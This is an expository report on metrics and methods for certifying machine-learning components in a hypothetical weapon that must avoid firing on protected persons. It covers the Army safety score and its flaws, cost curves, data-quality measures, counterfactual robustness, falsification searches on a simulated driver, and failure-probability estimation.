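Suppose each correct answer has a weight of 1, each false alarm 10 and each missed person 1,000. For detector A, the weighted totals are 9,800 for correct answers, 1,900 for false alarms and 10,000 for missed people, so the score is 9,800 / 21,700, or 0.452. For detector B, correct answers also total 9,800, but false alarms total 100 and missed people 190,000, so the score is 9,800 / 199,900, or 0.049. The score correctly ranks A above B, although both have the same accuracy.

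Here are the same two detectors under other costs, with every correct answer still at 1.

| Cost of a missed person | Cost of a false alarm | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.772 | 0.339 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.452 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.452 |

The ranking of the detectors is fairly stable. Each detector misses people as often as the other raises false alarms, and A misses fewer, so A scores better whenever a missed person is given more weight than a false alarm. Two experts whose weights for a missed person differ tenfold would still choose A, as long as both consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The last row would suit a gun that defends a ship, where a false alarm is the deadly error, and B rightly ranks first there.

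They would disagree on whether detector A was good enough, because its score can fall from 0.98 to 0.05 when only the weights change. A rule such as "at least 0.8" is therefore meaningless until the weights are fixed, and anyone who sets them after seeing the test results can choose whether the detector passes.

A programme can also misapply the weights by confusing the labels. In Petty's example a positive is a target, so a false positive means shooting at something that is not a target. In this weapon a positive is a protected person, so the deadly error is a false negative. If the team assigns Petty's weights to the outcomes they were meant for, detector A scores 0.764 and detector B scores 0.333. If it copies the weights across by label, A scores 0.074 and B scores 0.320, and the Army buys B, which misses 190 people.

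A company can also raise its score by lowering the estimated cost of a miss. If the company selling B argues that an operator will catch nine in ten of its misses, the expected cost of a miss drops from 1,000 to 100, and B's score rises from 0.049 to 0.339. Werner and colleagues want the weights to reflect how the system is put together, so a real safeguard should lower the cost. But programmes already have a motive to overrate their operators when they choose a software control category, and the chance of a higher score gives them another. The claim is also harder to spot when it is built into a weight than when it is stated separately.

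### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

An average lets many easy successes offset a few lethal errors. If 90,000 pictures of empty fields were added to detector A's test set and A correctly reported them all clear, its score would rise from 0.452 to 0.893, but it would still miss the same ten people. Detector B's makers could raise its score above A's original 0.452 by adding about 147,000 easy pictures, without B finding one more medic.

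Petty's enhanced score deals with much of this. It drops the raw counts and uses the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f from the test, together with p, the share of cases that experts expect to contain a positive in real use:

correct part = wTP·p·(1 − m) + wTN·(1 − p)·(1 − f)

error part = wFN·p·m + wFP·(1 − p)·f

enhanced score = correct part / (correct part + error part)

Petty also has the experts estimate the total number of cases, but it cancels out. With p held at 5 percent, adding the 90,000 empty fields raises A only from 0.452 to 0.495, because they improve just the false-alarm rate. The enhanced score also changes when the weapon is moved to a different setting, and in a town where half of all cases contain a protected person, A falls to 0.088. But the experts have to get one more number right, and easy cases still dominate the score if protected persons are rare.

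Petty also faults Salman and colleagues' formula for its unstated assumption that every cost is positive. If the experts assign correct answers a cost of zero, which many people would think the natural choice, the numerator becomes zero. A and B then both score 0, as does every other classifier that makes a costly mistake. A perfect classifier's score is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

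An expert who regards a correct answer as a benefit may give it a negative cost, which causes a worse problem. If each correct answer costs −1 and a false alarm costs 10, A scores 98 when a missed person costs 780 and −98 when a missed person costs 800, and at 790 the formula divides by zero.

The underlying problem is that the formula puts the cost of correct answers in the numerator, so raising that cost raises the score. If every correct answer becomes ten times as costly, for example because each justified shot scatters more fragments, A's score rises from 0.452 to 0.892. A weapon whose proper use has become more harmful therefore gets a higher safety score. So the weights on correct answers cannot be costs in the ordinary sense, despite the definition, and behave more like credit for success.

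Petty's four-class example shows how much the score depends on the costs. They add up to 64, and correct answers have a cost of 1 in two classes and 0 in the other two, so correct answers in the latter two add nothing to the numerator. One of the weights for a correct answer is also ten times too large on the slide, at 0.15625 instead of 1/64, or 0.015625. This may be only a typing error, but if the four classes are equally common, it raises the score from 0.14 to 0.47.

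The score can be higher for the classifier that causes the greater loss by the experts' own estimates. Consider a detector that reports a protected person in every case, so that the gun never fires. It finds all 500 people and raises 9,500 false alarms. At the costs used for A and B (1, 10 and 1,000), its total loss is 95,500, less than half of B's 199,900. That total already includes the drawback of never firing, because the experts assigned a cost of 10 to each needless hold. Yet the detector's safety score is 0.005, a tenth of B's.

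The average loss per case, which is the fraction's denominator divided by the number of cases, is a simpler measure that avoids this problem. It is 2.17 for A, 9.55 for the detector that never lets the gun fire, and 19.99 for B. It ranks the three in the order the experts' costs imply, rises when any outcome becomes more costly, and works when correct answers have zero cost.

The cost curve, the other method that Petty presents, comes close to this. Drummond and Holte, two computer scientists, published it in 2006. In one version it plots, for every possible share p of positives, the expected cost of a classifier's errors as a fraction of what it would cost to get everything wrong. With C(miss) and C(alarm) for the costs of the two errors:

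y = [m·p·C(miss) + f·(1 − p)·C(alarm)] / [p·C(miss) + (1 − p)·C(alarm)]

Lower values are better. At p = 5 percent, A scores 0.02, the detector that blocks every shot scores 0.16 and B scores 0.32. A stays at 0.02 for every value of p because it gets 2 percent wrong on both kinds of case. Someone choosing between detectors can see which has the lower cost in open country and which in a town, without first agreeing on one value of p. The curve leaves out any cost of correct answers, which Petty lists as future work. It looks like the better of the two tools for deciding which detector to buy.

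### A separate limit on the worst error

Neither the safety score nor the cost curve sets a limit on any kind of error. As with any average, a large enough reduction in false alarms can offset the death of another medic. A programme that does not want that trade can set a separate limit, for example that the detector may miss no more than 3 percent of protected persons. Detector A passes because it misses 2 percent, while B misses 38 percent and fails regardless of the weights or the number of empty fields.

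A detector that never lets the gun fire would pass the limit, so detectors should also have to meet a limit on false alarms, say 5 percent. Average cost is a reasonable way to choose among the detectors that pass both.

This arrangement suits a release decision better than the score alone. An officer who has never seen the formula can understand and dispute "no more than three missed in a hundred". The limit does not depend on the cost assigned to a false alarm, and a new test can show that a component fails to meet it. Setting the limit at 3 percent is still a judgement, as is setting a cost at 1,000.

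A limit on the miss rate has weaknesses too. A's ten misses among 500 people give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 percent for the true miss rate, so the test does not show whether A meets a 3 percent limit. The company could also lower the measured miss rate by filling the test with easy positives, such as medics in bright vests at fifty metres. The limit therefore has to hold separately at dusk, in smoke and at long range, with enough protected persons in each group for a reliable estimate.

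The risk can also be high when the miss rate is low. A misses a protected person in 10 of 10,000 cases. If every miss ends in a death and nothing else prevents harm, the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E rates both A and B as High. B misses nineteen times as many people as A, a difference that the safety score or a simple miss rate shows and the matrix does not.

### What the Army checks before it issues a weapon

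The July 2021 version of Army Regulation 770-3, which the Armaments Center used, required the Army to certify equipment as safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it. Schumeg and Werner list the questions involved and the documents used to answer them, and the table gives a selection.

| | Questions | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Has the programme identified the hazards to soldiers, civilians and equipment, and removed or accepted them? Does the Army Evaluation Center confirm that the system is safe? | Safety certification and data package; the evaluators' safety confirmation; a system safety risk assessment or formal acceptance of the mishap risk; health hazard assessment; fuze safety board certification |
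| Suitable | Does the system meet its requirements? Is it reliable enough for its missions? How will it work in operational settings? Has someone assessed the software? | The Army Test and Evaluation Command's assessment; quality and reliability statement; software quality statement; assessment of how people and the system work together |
| Supportable | Who will maintain the software? Is there approved training? Do the units that will receive the system know it is coming? | Logistics certification; software supportability statement; training assessment; signed fielding agreement or plan |

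The full list has 27 entries. They cover explosives, radio interference with ammunition and nuclear licensing, and none is specifically about training data or a learned model.

Werner (2023), in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, explains that a Materiel Release Review Board brings the interested organisations together to review the documents. The board then decides whether fielding the system presents an acceptable risk. Werner, who works on assurance at the Center, is fairly optimistic about the existing paperwork. Werner treats bias in a classifier as a kind of failure, so the tests behind the reliability statement should reveal it. Werner's example of a gap that needs new work is data quality.

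The reliability tests will find a bias only if someone has thought of the cases in which it appears and included them. For a learned component, Werner's more useful point is that release covers a system only for its intended form, fit and function, and that use outside those bounds is cause for a new evaluation. If the Army had released the imaginary weapon for open country, moving it into a town should send it back for evaluation, even though the software is the same.

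As well as using the old documents, the Center's engineers interviewed the organisations involved in release and ranked the ways AI could disrupt the process. They then produced a roadmap of just over 100 initiatives, including the metrics project.

### An approval step for the learned model

Schumeg and Werner also proposed a change to the development process, which engineers often draw as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements to building the parts, and the right arm runs up through testing to use. Each step on the right checks the one across from it. Schumeg and Werner's version has seven steps.

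1. Set the requirements for the learned component, including any access points that testers will need.
2. Choose an algorithm and find data, given what the assessment will demand.
3. Curate the data and divide them for training and testing.
4. Train the algorithm, at the bottom of the V.
5. Test the learned model, on the reserved data and on specialised datasets if there are any.
6. Approve the learned model, with a safety assessment and certification.
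7. Integrate the model into the system and use it.

Approval is paired with the choice of algorithm and data, so certifiers judge what went into the model as well as how it performed. Use is paired with the requirements, because experience in the field produces new data and new demands. Someone also has to sign off on the model before it is integrated into a weapon. Once the complete gun is being tested on the range, a failure to identify a medic could come from the camera, the classifier, the display or the operator, and finding the cause takes time.

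An arrow in the diagram runs from testing back to curation, where the team splits the data again, adds to them or cleans them. This is sensible when a test fails, but if old test pictures end up in the new training set, the model will next be tested on pictures it has already learned from, and the result will overstate its performance. The approver would need a sealed test set that has not been used in any earlier round.

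The safety score fits most naturally into the approval of the learned model, since it needs only a trained classifier, a labelled test set and a list of costs. From there it could go into the release documents. Judging by what those documents are for, a score with weights from MIL-STD-882E would suit the safety data package or the risk assessment, and one with weights from the failure criteria would suit the quality and reliability statement. Werner and colleagues write that such a number would help an independent assessor understand a system's risk, but they do not assign it to a document.

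They also mention weights needed to meet "a specific threshold of safety" but do not say what the threshold is, and Petty's later slides do not give one. Schumeg and Werner's diagram requires a model's "confidence and fit values" to meet its requirements but does not specify the values. Omitting a threshold from a general method is defensible, because a threshold makes sense only for one weapon with one set of weights. But each programme then has to choose its own, and the published work gives no procedure for doing so.

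### After Phase I

Both approaches went on to Phase II. Applied Research in Acoustics received an award worth up to $1,149,247 in May 2024, according to HigherGov's contract record *W15QKN24C0038*. OptTek received a $1.2 million award on 28 June 2024, with an expected completion date of 28 June 2026, according to Federal Compass' *STTR Phase II Award for Verification, Validation, Assurance, and Trust*.

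Petty's enhanced score and list of faults came out of Phase II, so the project has examined its own metric critically. By September 2025, DEVCOM Armaments Center's *DEVCOM AC Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Systems Engineering (SE) Perspectives* (2025) was recommending Petty's talk on safety scores and cost curves, OptTek's talk on stress-testing learned systems, and a Michigan Technological University talk on qualifying systems that learn by trial and error. This suggests continuing interest but does not show that any weapon has gone through materiel release with a safety score in its file.

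Meanwhile, the Army changed the release process that the metrics were supposed to support. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, announced in July that a new policy replaces the process in Regulation 770-3, though the regulation itself has yet to be updated. Equipment must still be safe, suitable and supportable, but the Portfolio Acquisition Executives, who are also responsible for delivering it, now decide whether to release it.

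Programmes now start from their own tolerance for risk, which they judge by factors such as urgency, complexity and how many units will get the system, and pick the relevant requirements from a library. Previously, they started from a long checklist and argued for removing items. Early on, programmes now also sign a Materiel Release Agreement with the safety, test and support specialists, which defines the evidence needed for the release decision.

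The Army tested this in a six-month pilot with 26 programmes, some of them in a control group. McCallum, who leads materiel release policy for the Army, calls the pilot a clear success and reports less paperwork and faster decisions. One family of drones reached soldiers more than eight months sooner. McCallum gives no figures on whether the systems were as safe as those in the control group, and six months would be a short time to find out.

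The new process could either help or harm the safety of a learned component. A programme could use a Materiel Release Agreement to set the weights, the limit on missed persons and the composition of the test set before anyone has seen a result, which would remove the chief objection to the safety score. The old checklist had no entry for a learned model, so a programme loses little by giving it up. However, nothing in McCallum's account obliges a programme to pick such a requirement from the library, and the executive who makes the release decision is also accountable for delivering on time. McCallum sees this as putting authority where accountability lies. That is a reasonable argument about delays, but it also leaves an executive who will be blamed for a late weapon to decide whether the risk of missing a medic justifies a delay.

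The separate rules on accepting risk limit that freedom somewhat. McCallum mentions no change to these rules, so a weapon with detector A and no other safeguard would still be rated High risk and need the top acquisition official's signature.

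## Measuring training data and searching a trained model for failures

A safety score measures how a classifier did on one set of labelled cases, but not whether the training data were sound or how the classifier behaves on cases that nobody collected. In the Army project that extended the safety score to armaments, Werner and colleagues worked on both problems. They adopted six measures of data quality from a University of Potsdam study and developed software that searches for inputs on which a trained model fails.

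### Six numbers for a dataset

*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) defines the six measures for tables. Each row is one case, and each column, or feature, records one fact about it. A separate target column holds the answer the model should learn. The imaginary weapon works from pictures, so suppose it also keeps a log of 1,000 sightings, with columns for range, air temperature, weather and clothing, and a target column for whether the person was protected. In the formulas, n is the number of rows.

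| Measure | Formula | Fault in the log | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | 1 − the average over all columns of (cells to replace / n) | 40 rows have "mist" where the rest have "fog" | 0.99 |
| Completeness | 1 − the average over all columns of (missing cells / n) | 200 rows lack a temperature | 0.95 |
| Feature accuracy, categories | The average over category columns of 1 − (wrong cells / n) | 50 rows give the wrong clothing | 0.975 |
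| Feature accuracy, numbers | The average over number columns of 1 − (mean error / mean true value) | Ranges average 600 m and are wrong by 30 m on average | 0.975 |
| Target accuracy | 1 − (wrong labels / n) | 20 labels are wrong | 0.98 |
| Uniqueness | (distinct rows − 1) / (n − 1) | Only 900 rows are distinct | 0.90 |
| Class balance | 1 − (imbalance / worst possible imbalance) | 50 rows have the label "protected" and 950 do not | 0.05 |

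Imbalance is the sum of the differences in size between every pair of classes. For m classes, the worst case is ⌈m/2⌉ × ⌊m/2⌋ × the size of the largest class, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two classes, the formula reduces to the size of the smaller class divided by the size of the larger, here 50 / 950.

The formula for numerical accuracy has no lower limit, as Budach and colleagues acknowledge, although Werner and colleagues describe all six measures as running from 0 to 1. Its value can also depend on the units. If the true temperature averages 2 °C and the thermometer is wrong by 3 °C on average, the temperature column scores −0.5 in degrees Celsius but 0.99 in kelvin.

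A team can count missing cells, duplicates and class sizes from the log alone, but it needs the true values to calculate the log's accuracy. If it had all the true values, it would correct the log, so in practice it would have to estimate accuracy by checking a sample by hand.

The totals can also hide where the faults are. Suppose all 20 wrong labels belong to protected persons logged as unprotected. The log then contains 70 protected persons, more than a quarter of them mislabelled, but its target accuracy is still 0.98.

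None of the six measures shows whether the data cover the conditions of use. To address this, Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measure coverage by checking which combinations of conditions, such as fog at night, are absent from a test set. Engineers then collect cases to fill the gaps, leaving out combinations too unlikely to matter, such as sun with snow and a rainbow. If the model does worse on the enlarged test set, the new cases have exposed a weakness. Performance fell in both of their trials, one on recognising stop signs and the other on finding railway tracks in images.

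The six measures also leave out the amount of data. The National Academies recommend assessing this with a learning curve, which plots a component's accuracy against the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising, more data will improve accuracy.

### What happened when researchers spoiled the data

Budach and colleagues tested how much each measure affects a trained model. They ran 15 algorithms on nine tables of between 1,000 and about 15,000 rows, on subjects such as bank loans, phone customers and house prices. Five were classifiers, ranging from a decision tree to a small neural network. The other ten predicted numbers or grouped similar cases.

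For the classifiers, the researchers used 80 percent of each table for training and 20 percent for testing. They lowered one aspect of data quality at a time, mostly in steps of a tenth, through changes such as deleting cells, swapping labels and adding duplicates. They degraded the training data, the test data or both, and averaged the results of five runs for each setting. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes.

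| Quality lowered | Effect of spoiling only the training data | Effect of spoiling only the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | Small | Slight, slow decline |
| Completeness | Little loss with under 40 percent of cells missing | Faster decline, ending below a classifier that always gives the commonest answer |
| Feature accuracy | Often small at first, then a steep fall | Steady decline |
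| Target accuracy | With 20 percent of labels wrong, most classifiers lost no more than 10 percent of F1 | With 20 percent of labels wrong, models looked up to 10 percent worse than they were |
| Uniqueness | Small, except on the smallest table | Small |
| Class balance | Small until the imbalance became extreme | Varied by table |

Classifiers trained on data with gaps performed better on test data with gaps. If a weapon's sensors sometimes drop out, its classifier should therefore be trained on some incomplete records, even though these lower the completeness of the training set.

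The finding about wrong labels offers little reassurance for a weapon, because a detector can lose less than 10 percent of its F1 and still miss many more protected persons. Detectors A and B from the discussion of the safety score miss 10 and 190 of 500 protected persons, respectively. Their F1 scores, averaged over both classes as in the study, are 0.91 and 0.87. The difference is about 4 percent, so a programme that tolerated a 10 percent loss would accept the change from A to B. A safety team would need to repeat the experiment and measure the miss rate.

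The study also used simple models and changed one quality at a time. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 19 algorithms, still using tabular data. For images, a team can count duplicates, wrong labels and the images in each class in the same way, but completeness is harder to define because a black pixel may come from a dead sensor or a night scene.

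The errors were also random. *QuAIL* (2026), a paper on training with corrupted data, notes that real errors often follow a pattern and that small errors in an important feature can have outsized effects. A thermometer that fails only in extreme cold removes the records a model would use to learn about extreme cold, which does much more harm than deleting the same number of readings at random.

### Setting a minimum by deliberate degradation

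Werner and colleagues use this kind of experiment to set requirements. The project developed procedures that lower a dataset to a chosen quality value, so that engineers can measure how the system performs at that value. Suppose a team blanks out a growing share of the sensor readings in detector A's test set. The limits are 3 percent for missed persons and 5 percent for false alarms. The following results are invented.

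| Completeness | Protected persons missed | False alarms | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 2.4% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 4.4% | No |
| 0.6 | 6.6% | 7.0% | No |

The minimum acceptable completeness is 0.8. But with 500 protected persons in the test, a miss rate of 2.8 percent is only 14 misses, and the true rate could be as high as 4.6 percent. The team would need a larger test before relying on the 0.8 minimum.

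This experiment does not change the model, so it shows how good the sensor feed must be in the field. To find out how good the training data must be, the team would instead degrade the training set in steps, retrain the model at each step and test every version on the same clean data. The minimum quality required can be very different for the sensor feed and the training data, as the Potsdam results for missing cells show.

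Werner and colleagues suggest basing minimum values on how reliable the sensors and data feeds are expected to be. They also suggest entering the results in the system's failure modes and effects analysis, a standard table of the ways each part can fail and the effects. A row for "thermal camera loses a fifth of its readings" can then include how many more medics the detector misses. But the degraded data has to imitate the real fault, and a camera usually loses its readings all at once or along one edge.

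Foroni, Lissandrini and Velegrakis (2021), in *Estimating the extent of the effects of data quality through observations*, object to any quality figure that ignores the task. The usual measures compare a dataset with an ideal clean one, which normally does not exist. Even where it does, the same deviation may ruin one analysis and leave another untouched. They therefore define the quality of a dataset D for a task T as:

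quality = score(c(D) × f)

Here c(D) is a measured fault, such as the share of missing cells, and f is the task's sensitivity to that fault. To estimate f, the software adds more of the fault to the available data and records how much the results change.

One study introduced ten kinds of error into a table of airline data, at levels from 5 to 90 percent. Numbers in the wrong scale did the most damage to grouping similar records. For classification, missing values were among the worst errors, while shuffling words or replacing them with acronyms made almost no difference.

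The objection is right, and Werner and colleagues accept it. It rules out certifying a dataset as fit for general use because it scores, say, 0.95. Deliberate degradation still works because the team tests a particular model on a particular task, but the resulting minimum applies only to that model, so the developers have to repeat the steps if they change the algorithm.

Foroni and colleagues also found that results did not always worsen steadily as errors increased. Some curves were flat, some turned back up, and others were irregular. A team that tests only two or three error levels may therefore infer a minimum from a curve that has none. Starting with faulty data adds further uncertainty, because adding errors may have a different effect from removing existing ones.

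### Distance to the nearest error

Good data do not guarantee a good model, so the project also tested models directly. One of its measures is the counterfactual robustness score, or CERScore, which Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, introduced. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different answer from the model. The score is the average distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual:

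CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

E is the average over inputs x, d is a chosen distance measure, and c* is the closest input to x that the model classifies differently. A low score means that small changes, accidental or hostile, can change the model's classification.

A toy classifier, unsuitable for real use, illustrates the calculation. It uses two features, each from 0 to 10: how much of a medical emblem is visible (a) and how still the person is (b). It classifies the person as "protected" if 3a + 4b is at least 35 and as "fighter" otherwise. The boundary is the straight line 3a + 4b = 35, and the distance from any point (a, b) to it is |3a + 4b − 35| / 5.

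| Person | a | b | 3a + 4b | Answer | Distance to a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8 | 8 | 56 | Protected | 4.2 |
| X | 4 | 7 | 40 | Protected | 1.0 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 18 | Fighter | 3.4 |
| Z | 6 | 3 | 30 | Fighter | 1.0 |

The CERScore is (4.2 + 1.0 + 3.4 + 1.0) / 4, or 2.4.

Now suppose the developers split "protected" into "medic", when a is at least 4.5, and "civilian", when a is lower. W becomes a medic who is 3.5 from being called a civilian, and X becomes a civilian who is 0.5 from being called a medic. The score drops to 2.1, although the weapon is no more likely to fire at either of them.

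To deal with this, the Army project's variant has engineers name a protected class and a target class, and measures only the distance between them, because that is where a mistake is dangerous. If medics and civilians together form the protected class and fighters form the target class, the result is (4.2 + 1.0) / 2, or 2.6, both before and after the split.

The variant is better suited to a weapon, but it is still an average, so W's distance of 4.2 offsets X's distance of only 1.0 from being mistaken for a fighter. A release authority would learn more from the shortest distance, or from the share of protected persons whose distance from the boundary is smaller than the sensor's normal error.

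A more serious fault is that Sharma and colleagues' definition ignores whether the original answer was right. Adding a medic at a = 1, b = 1, whom the toy classifier wrongly calls a fighter, raises the original two-class score from 2.4 to 3.04, because this medic is 5.6 from the boundary, far on the wrong side. A classifier that always answers "fighter" has no counterfactuals, so no classifier could be more robust under this definition. The score is useful only when reported with the miss rate, and a team should calculate it from correctly classified cases.

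Geometry gives the exact distance in the toy example, but real models need a search, for which Sharma and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It generates random inputs that the model answers differently from the original, keeps the closest ones, alters and recombines them, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. It needs only the model's answers, which helps if a supplier will not reveal the weights. But the search may miss the nearest counterfactual, in which case it overestimates the distance and makes the model look more robust than it is.

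In the paper's tests, the score showed differences between models that accuracy did not. On a small set of flower measurements, a decision tree and a neural network were both 95.67 percent accurate, but the tree scored 0.132 and the network 0.241 after adjusting for the spread of the data. Altered images that looked almost the same as the originals also caused errors in a network that read handwritten digits with 99.46 percent accuracy.

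The reported scores for three large image networks were 1.17, 1.08 and 1.06, based on 5,000 pictures. The ranking matched that of an older method that needs access to a model's internals. Distance here is one divided by an index of image similarity, so identical pictures are at distance 1 and all three scores are near the bottom of the scale. The confidence intervals of the two lower scores overlap, so the test does not clearly separate those two networks.

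The result depends on what counts as a small change. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) criticises the CERTIFAI search for minimising distance while ignoring sparsity, which is how few features change. An enemy with a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, and a search for the smallest overall change may never test such a change. The paper's own search optimises several objectives at once. British researchers working on underwater vehicles measure robustness as a proportion of nearby inputs instead of using the nearest error.

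The Army project's software handles numerical and categorical features, and the team tried it on a model that classifies plant cover in wilderness areas. Werner and colleagues give no scores, so the trial shows that the calculation can be done but not whether the variant would help anyone choose a safer weapon.

### Searching for a crash

Unlike a CERScore, which is computed only around known inputs, falsification searches anywhere for a way to violate a safety condition, such as "the cars never touch". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines falsification as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. Engineers state the condition, choose a number that shows how far each run was from violating it, and use an optimiser to minimise that number.

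The project demonstrated this on a simulated car that follows another, using an open-source neural network as the driver. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the game. Each drive lasts 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly goes straight, accelerates, slows down, changes lane or brakes hard, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard. The following car must stay close to the lead car without hitting it, and receives the lead car's position and speed 0.7 seconds late.

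Werner and colleagues ran three searches:

| What the optimiser varied | What it tried to achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single input to the network, with the car correctly placed and pointing straight | The highest probability of an unwanted turn | Several failures, all outside the feasible domain of the simulation |
| The lead car's sequence of actions | The smallest gap between the cars | Several sequences that ended in a collision |
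| The lead car's sequence of actions | The greatest distance from the centre of the road | Sequences that made the following car leave the road |

The unwanted turns came from inputs that could not arise in the game, because the optimiser could combine positions and speeds that no real drive would produce. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem when an unrestricted search returned a body-mass index of 10.1 as a patient's target. Searching over the lead car's actions avoids this problem, because the simulator computes the following car's inputs, so only reachable ones occur.

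A programme should still be careful about dismissing failures outside the domain, because a broken sensor can report a position and speed that no car could have, and the network would act on them.

The collisions are stronger evidence. Each one is a complete sequence that an engineer can replay, and good average performance doesn't cancel it out. They prove that the driver can crash in the simulator, but not how often it would. At least one hard brake occurs in about one drive in 25, so a crash that needs only one hard brake could be fairly common, while a crash that needs five would happen at most once in about two billion drives. Werner and colleagues do not report how likely their sequences were, though they recommend investigating the severity and likelihood of any failures a search finds.

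A failure's low likelihood is less reassuring in war, because the figure of two in a thousand applies to a lead car that acts at random. An enemy who discovers that five hard brakes cause a crash can do this deliberately.

Werner and colleagues suggest that developers add the failures to the training, or that the programme forbid operation in conditions where the model is known to fail. After retraining, the team has to run a new search instead of replaying the old sequences.

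### When a search finds nothing

If the same search had found no collision, it could still have missed one. The lead car makes 20 choices from five actions, which allows about 95 trillion sequences, and a million simulated drives would cover roughly one in 95 million of them. The optimiser is supposed to make up for this by concentrating on promising sequences, but it can get stuck on one kind of near miss and never try another. If the gap between the cars doesn't indicate that a crash is near, the optimiser has nothing to guide its search.

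A search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate either. The earlier calculation for failure-free trials assumes that trials are drawn at random from the operational profile, and an optimiser doesn't choose runs that way. A supplier with a weak optimiser and little computing power will also find fewer failures than a diligent one, so judging suppliers by how few failures they find can reward poor work.

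A team can make the result more informative by planting failures. It could train a second driver to crash after one particular sequence and check whether the search finds the crash. If the search misses it, finding no failures in the real driver is only weak evidence that there are none.

A formal proof would cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones. For the toy classifier, the geometry proves that no input less than 1.0 away from person X gets the answer "fighter". Proofs for neural networks need access to the weights. They are still not feasible for large networks, but the driver in the game is small enough that a proof about its answers may be feasible. A proof that it never crashes would also have to include the motion of both cars.

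A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. Proving that no small change to an image's pixels makes the model classify a medic as a fighter would not show how the model handles a new type of uniform. The proof would still be much stronger evidence than a search that found no failures, because it rules out a whole class of failure and does not depend on how good the optimiser is.

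Methods that estimate the probability of failure fall between these two. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failures rather than any failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, so it estimates the probability over the whole range of failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the process of estimating this probability also finds failures and shows which are most likely.

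The risk matrix requires a probability, so these methods would serve a release decision better than a list of crashes. Unlike falsification, they need an operational profile. The designers of the driving game wrote that profile themselves, but somebody has to find out what it is for a weapon.

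## Failure probability in expected use: the British underwater-vehicle study

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes in full a method for calculating the probability that a classifier will get its next input wrong. The method combines tests of the classifier with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use. The team, from Liverpool, Heriot-Watt, Imperial College London and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), tried the method on an underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle. Dstl, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, helped pay for the work.

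A list of faults cannot replace such a probability, as Zhao (2026), one of the developers, later explained in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The paper cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A search that finds a hundred ways to make a driver crash could therefore have found a hundred faults that would each cause a crash only once in 5,000 years.

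### From cells to one number

The metric is the probability of misclassification per random input, λ. If w(x) is the probability density of input x in real use, and I(x) is 1 when the classifier gets x wrong and 0 when it gets x right, then:

λ = ∫ I(x) w(x) dx

Nobody can check every possible input, so the method approximates the integral in four steps.

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
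2. Estimate each cell's weight, w, which is the probability that the next input falls in it.
3. Estimate each cell's error share, e, which is the proportion of inputs in it that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two for each cell, add up the products, and attach a confidence bound.

The sum λ = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … runs over all the cells. The example for the imaginary weapon uses only three cells, which are far broader than real ones would be. The two right-hand columns show what happens when the unit moves to a smokier place.

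| Cell | Error share | Weight | Product | Weight after the move | Product after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, clear air | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.00007 | 0.40 | 0.00004 |
| Town, clear air | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 0.30 | 0.00030 |
| Smoke | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00250 | 0.30 | 0.01500 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.00282 | 1.00 | 0.01534 |

Smoke accounts for 5 percent of the inputs and 89 percent of the errors. Removing every error in open country, where the weapon spends most of its time, would lower the first total by less than 3 percent. After the move, the total is more than five times as high, although the model is unchanged.

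Even the lower total, a failure probability of 0.00282, is not small for a weapon in steady use, because it gives a 94 percent chance of at least one error over 1,000 independent inputs.

The result also depends on what counts as an input and what counts as an error. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view, because later frames of the same object are not independent of the first. They also count only errors that affect safety. For the weapon, that would mean counting cases where it fails to recognise a protected person and ignoring cases where it holds fire needlessly.

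A low λ across all inputs can still allow frequent misses of protected persons. If only 2 percent of inputs contain a protected person, a classifier with λ below 0.001 could miss nearly one such person in twenty, because the other 98 percent of inputs offer no chance to miss anyone. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) avoids this problem in its stop-sign recogniser example by testing only on pictures that contain a stop sign. A weapons programme should likewise test for missed protected persons using only inputs that contain one.

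### Weights, error shares and the bound

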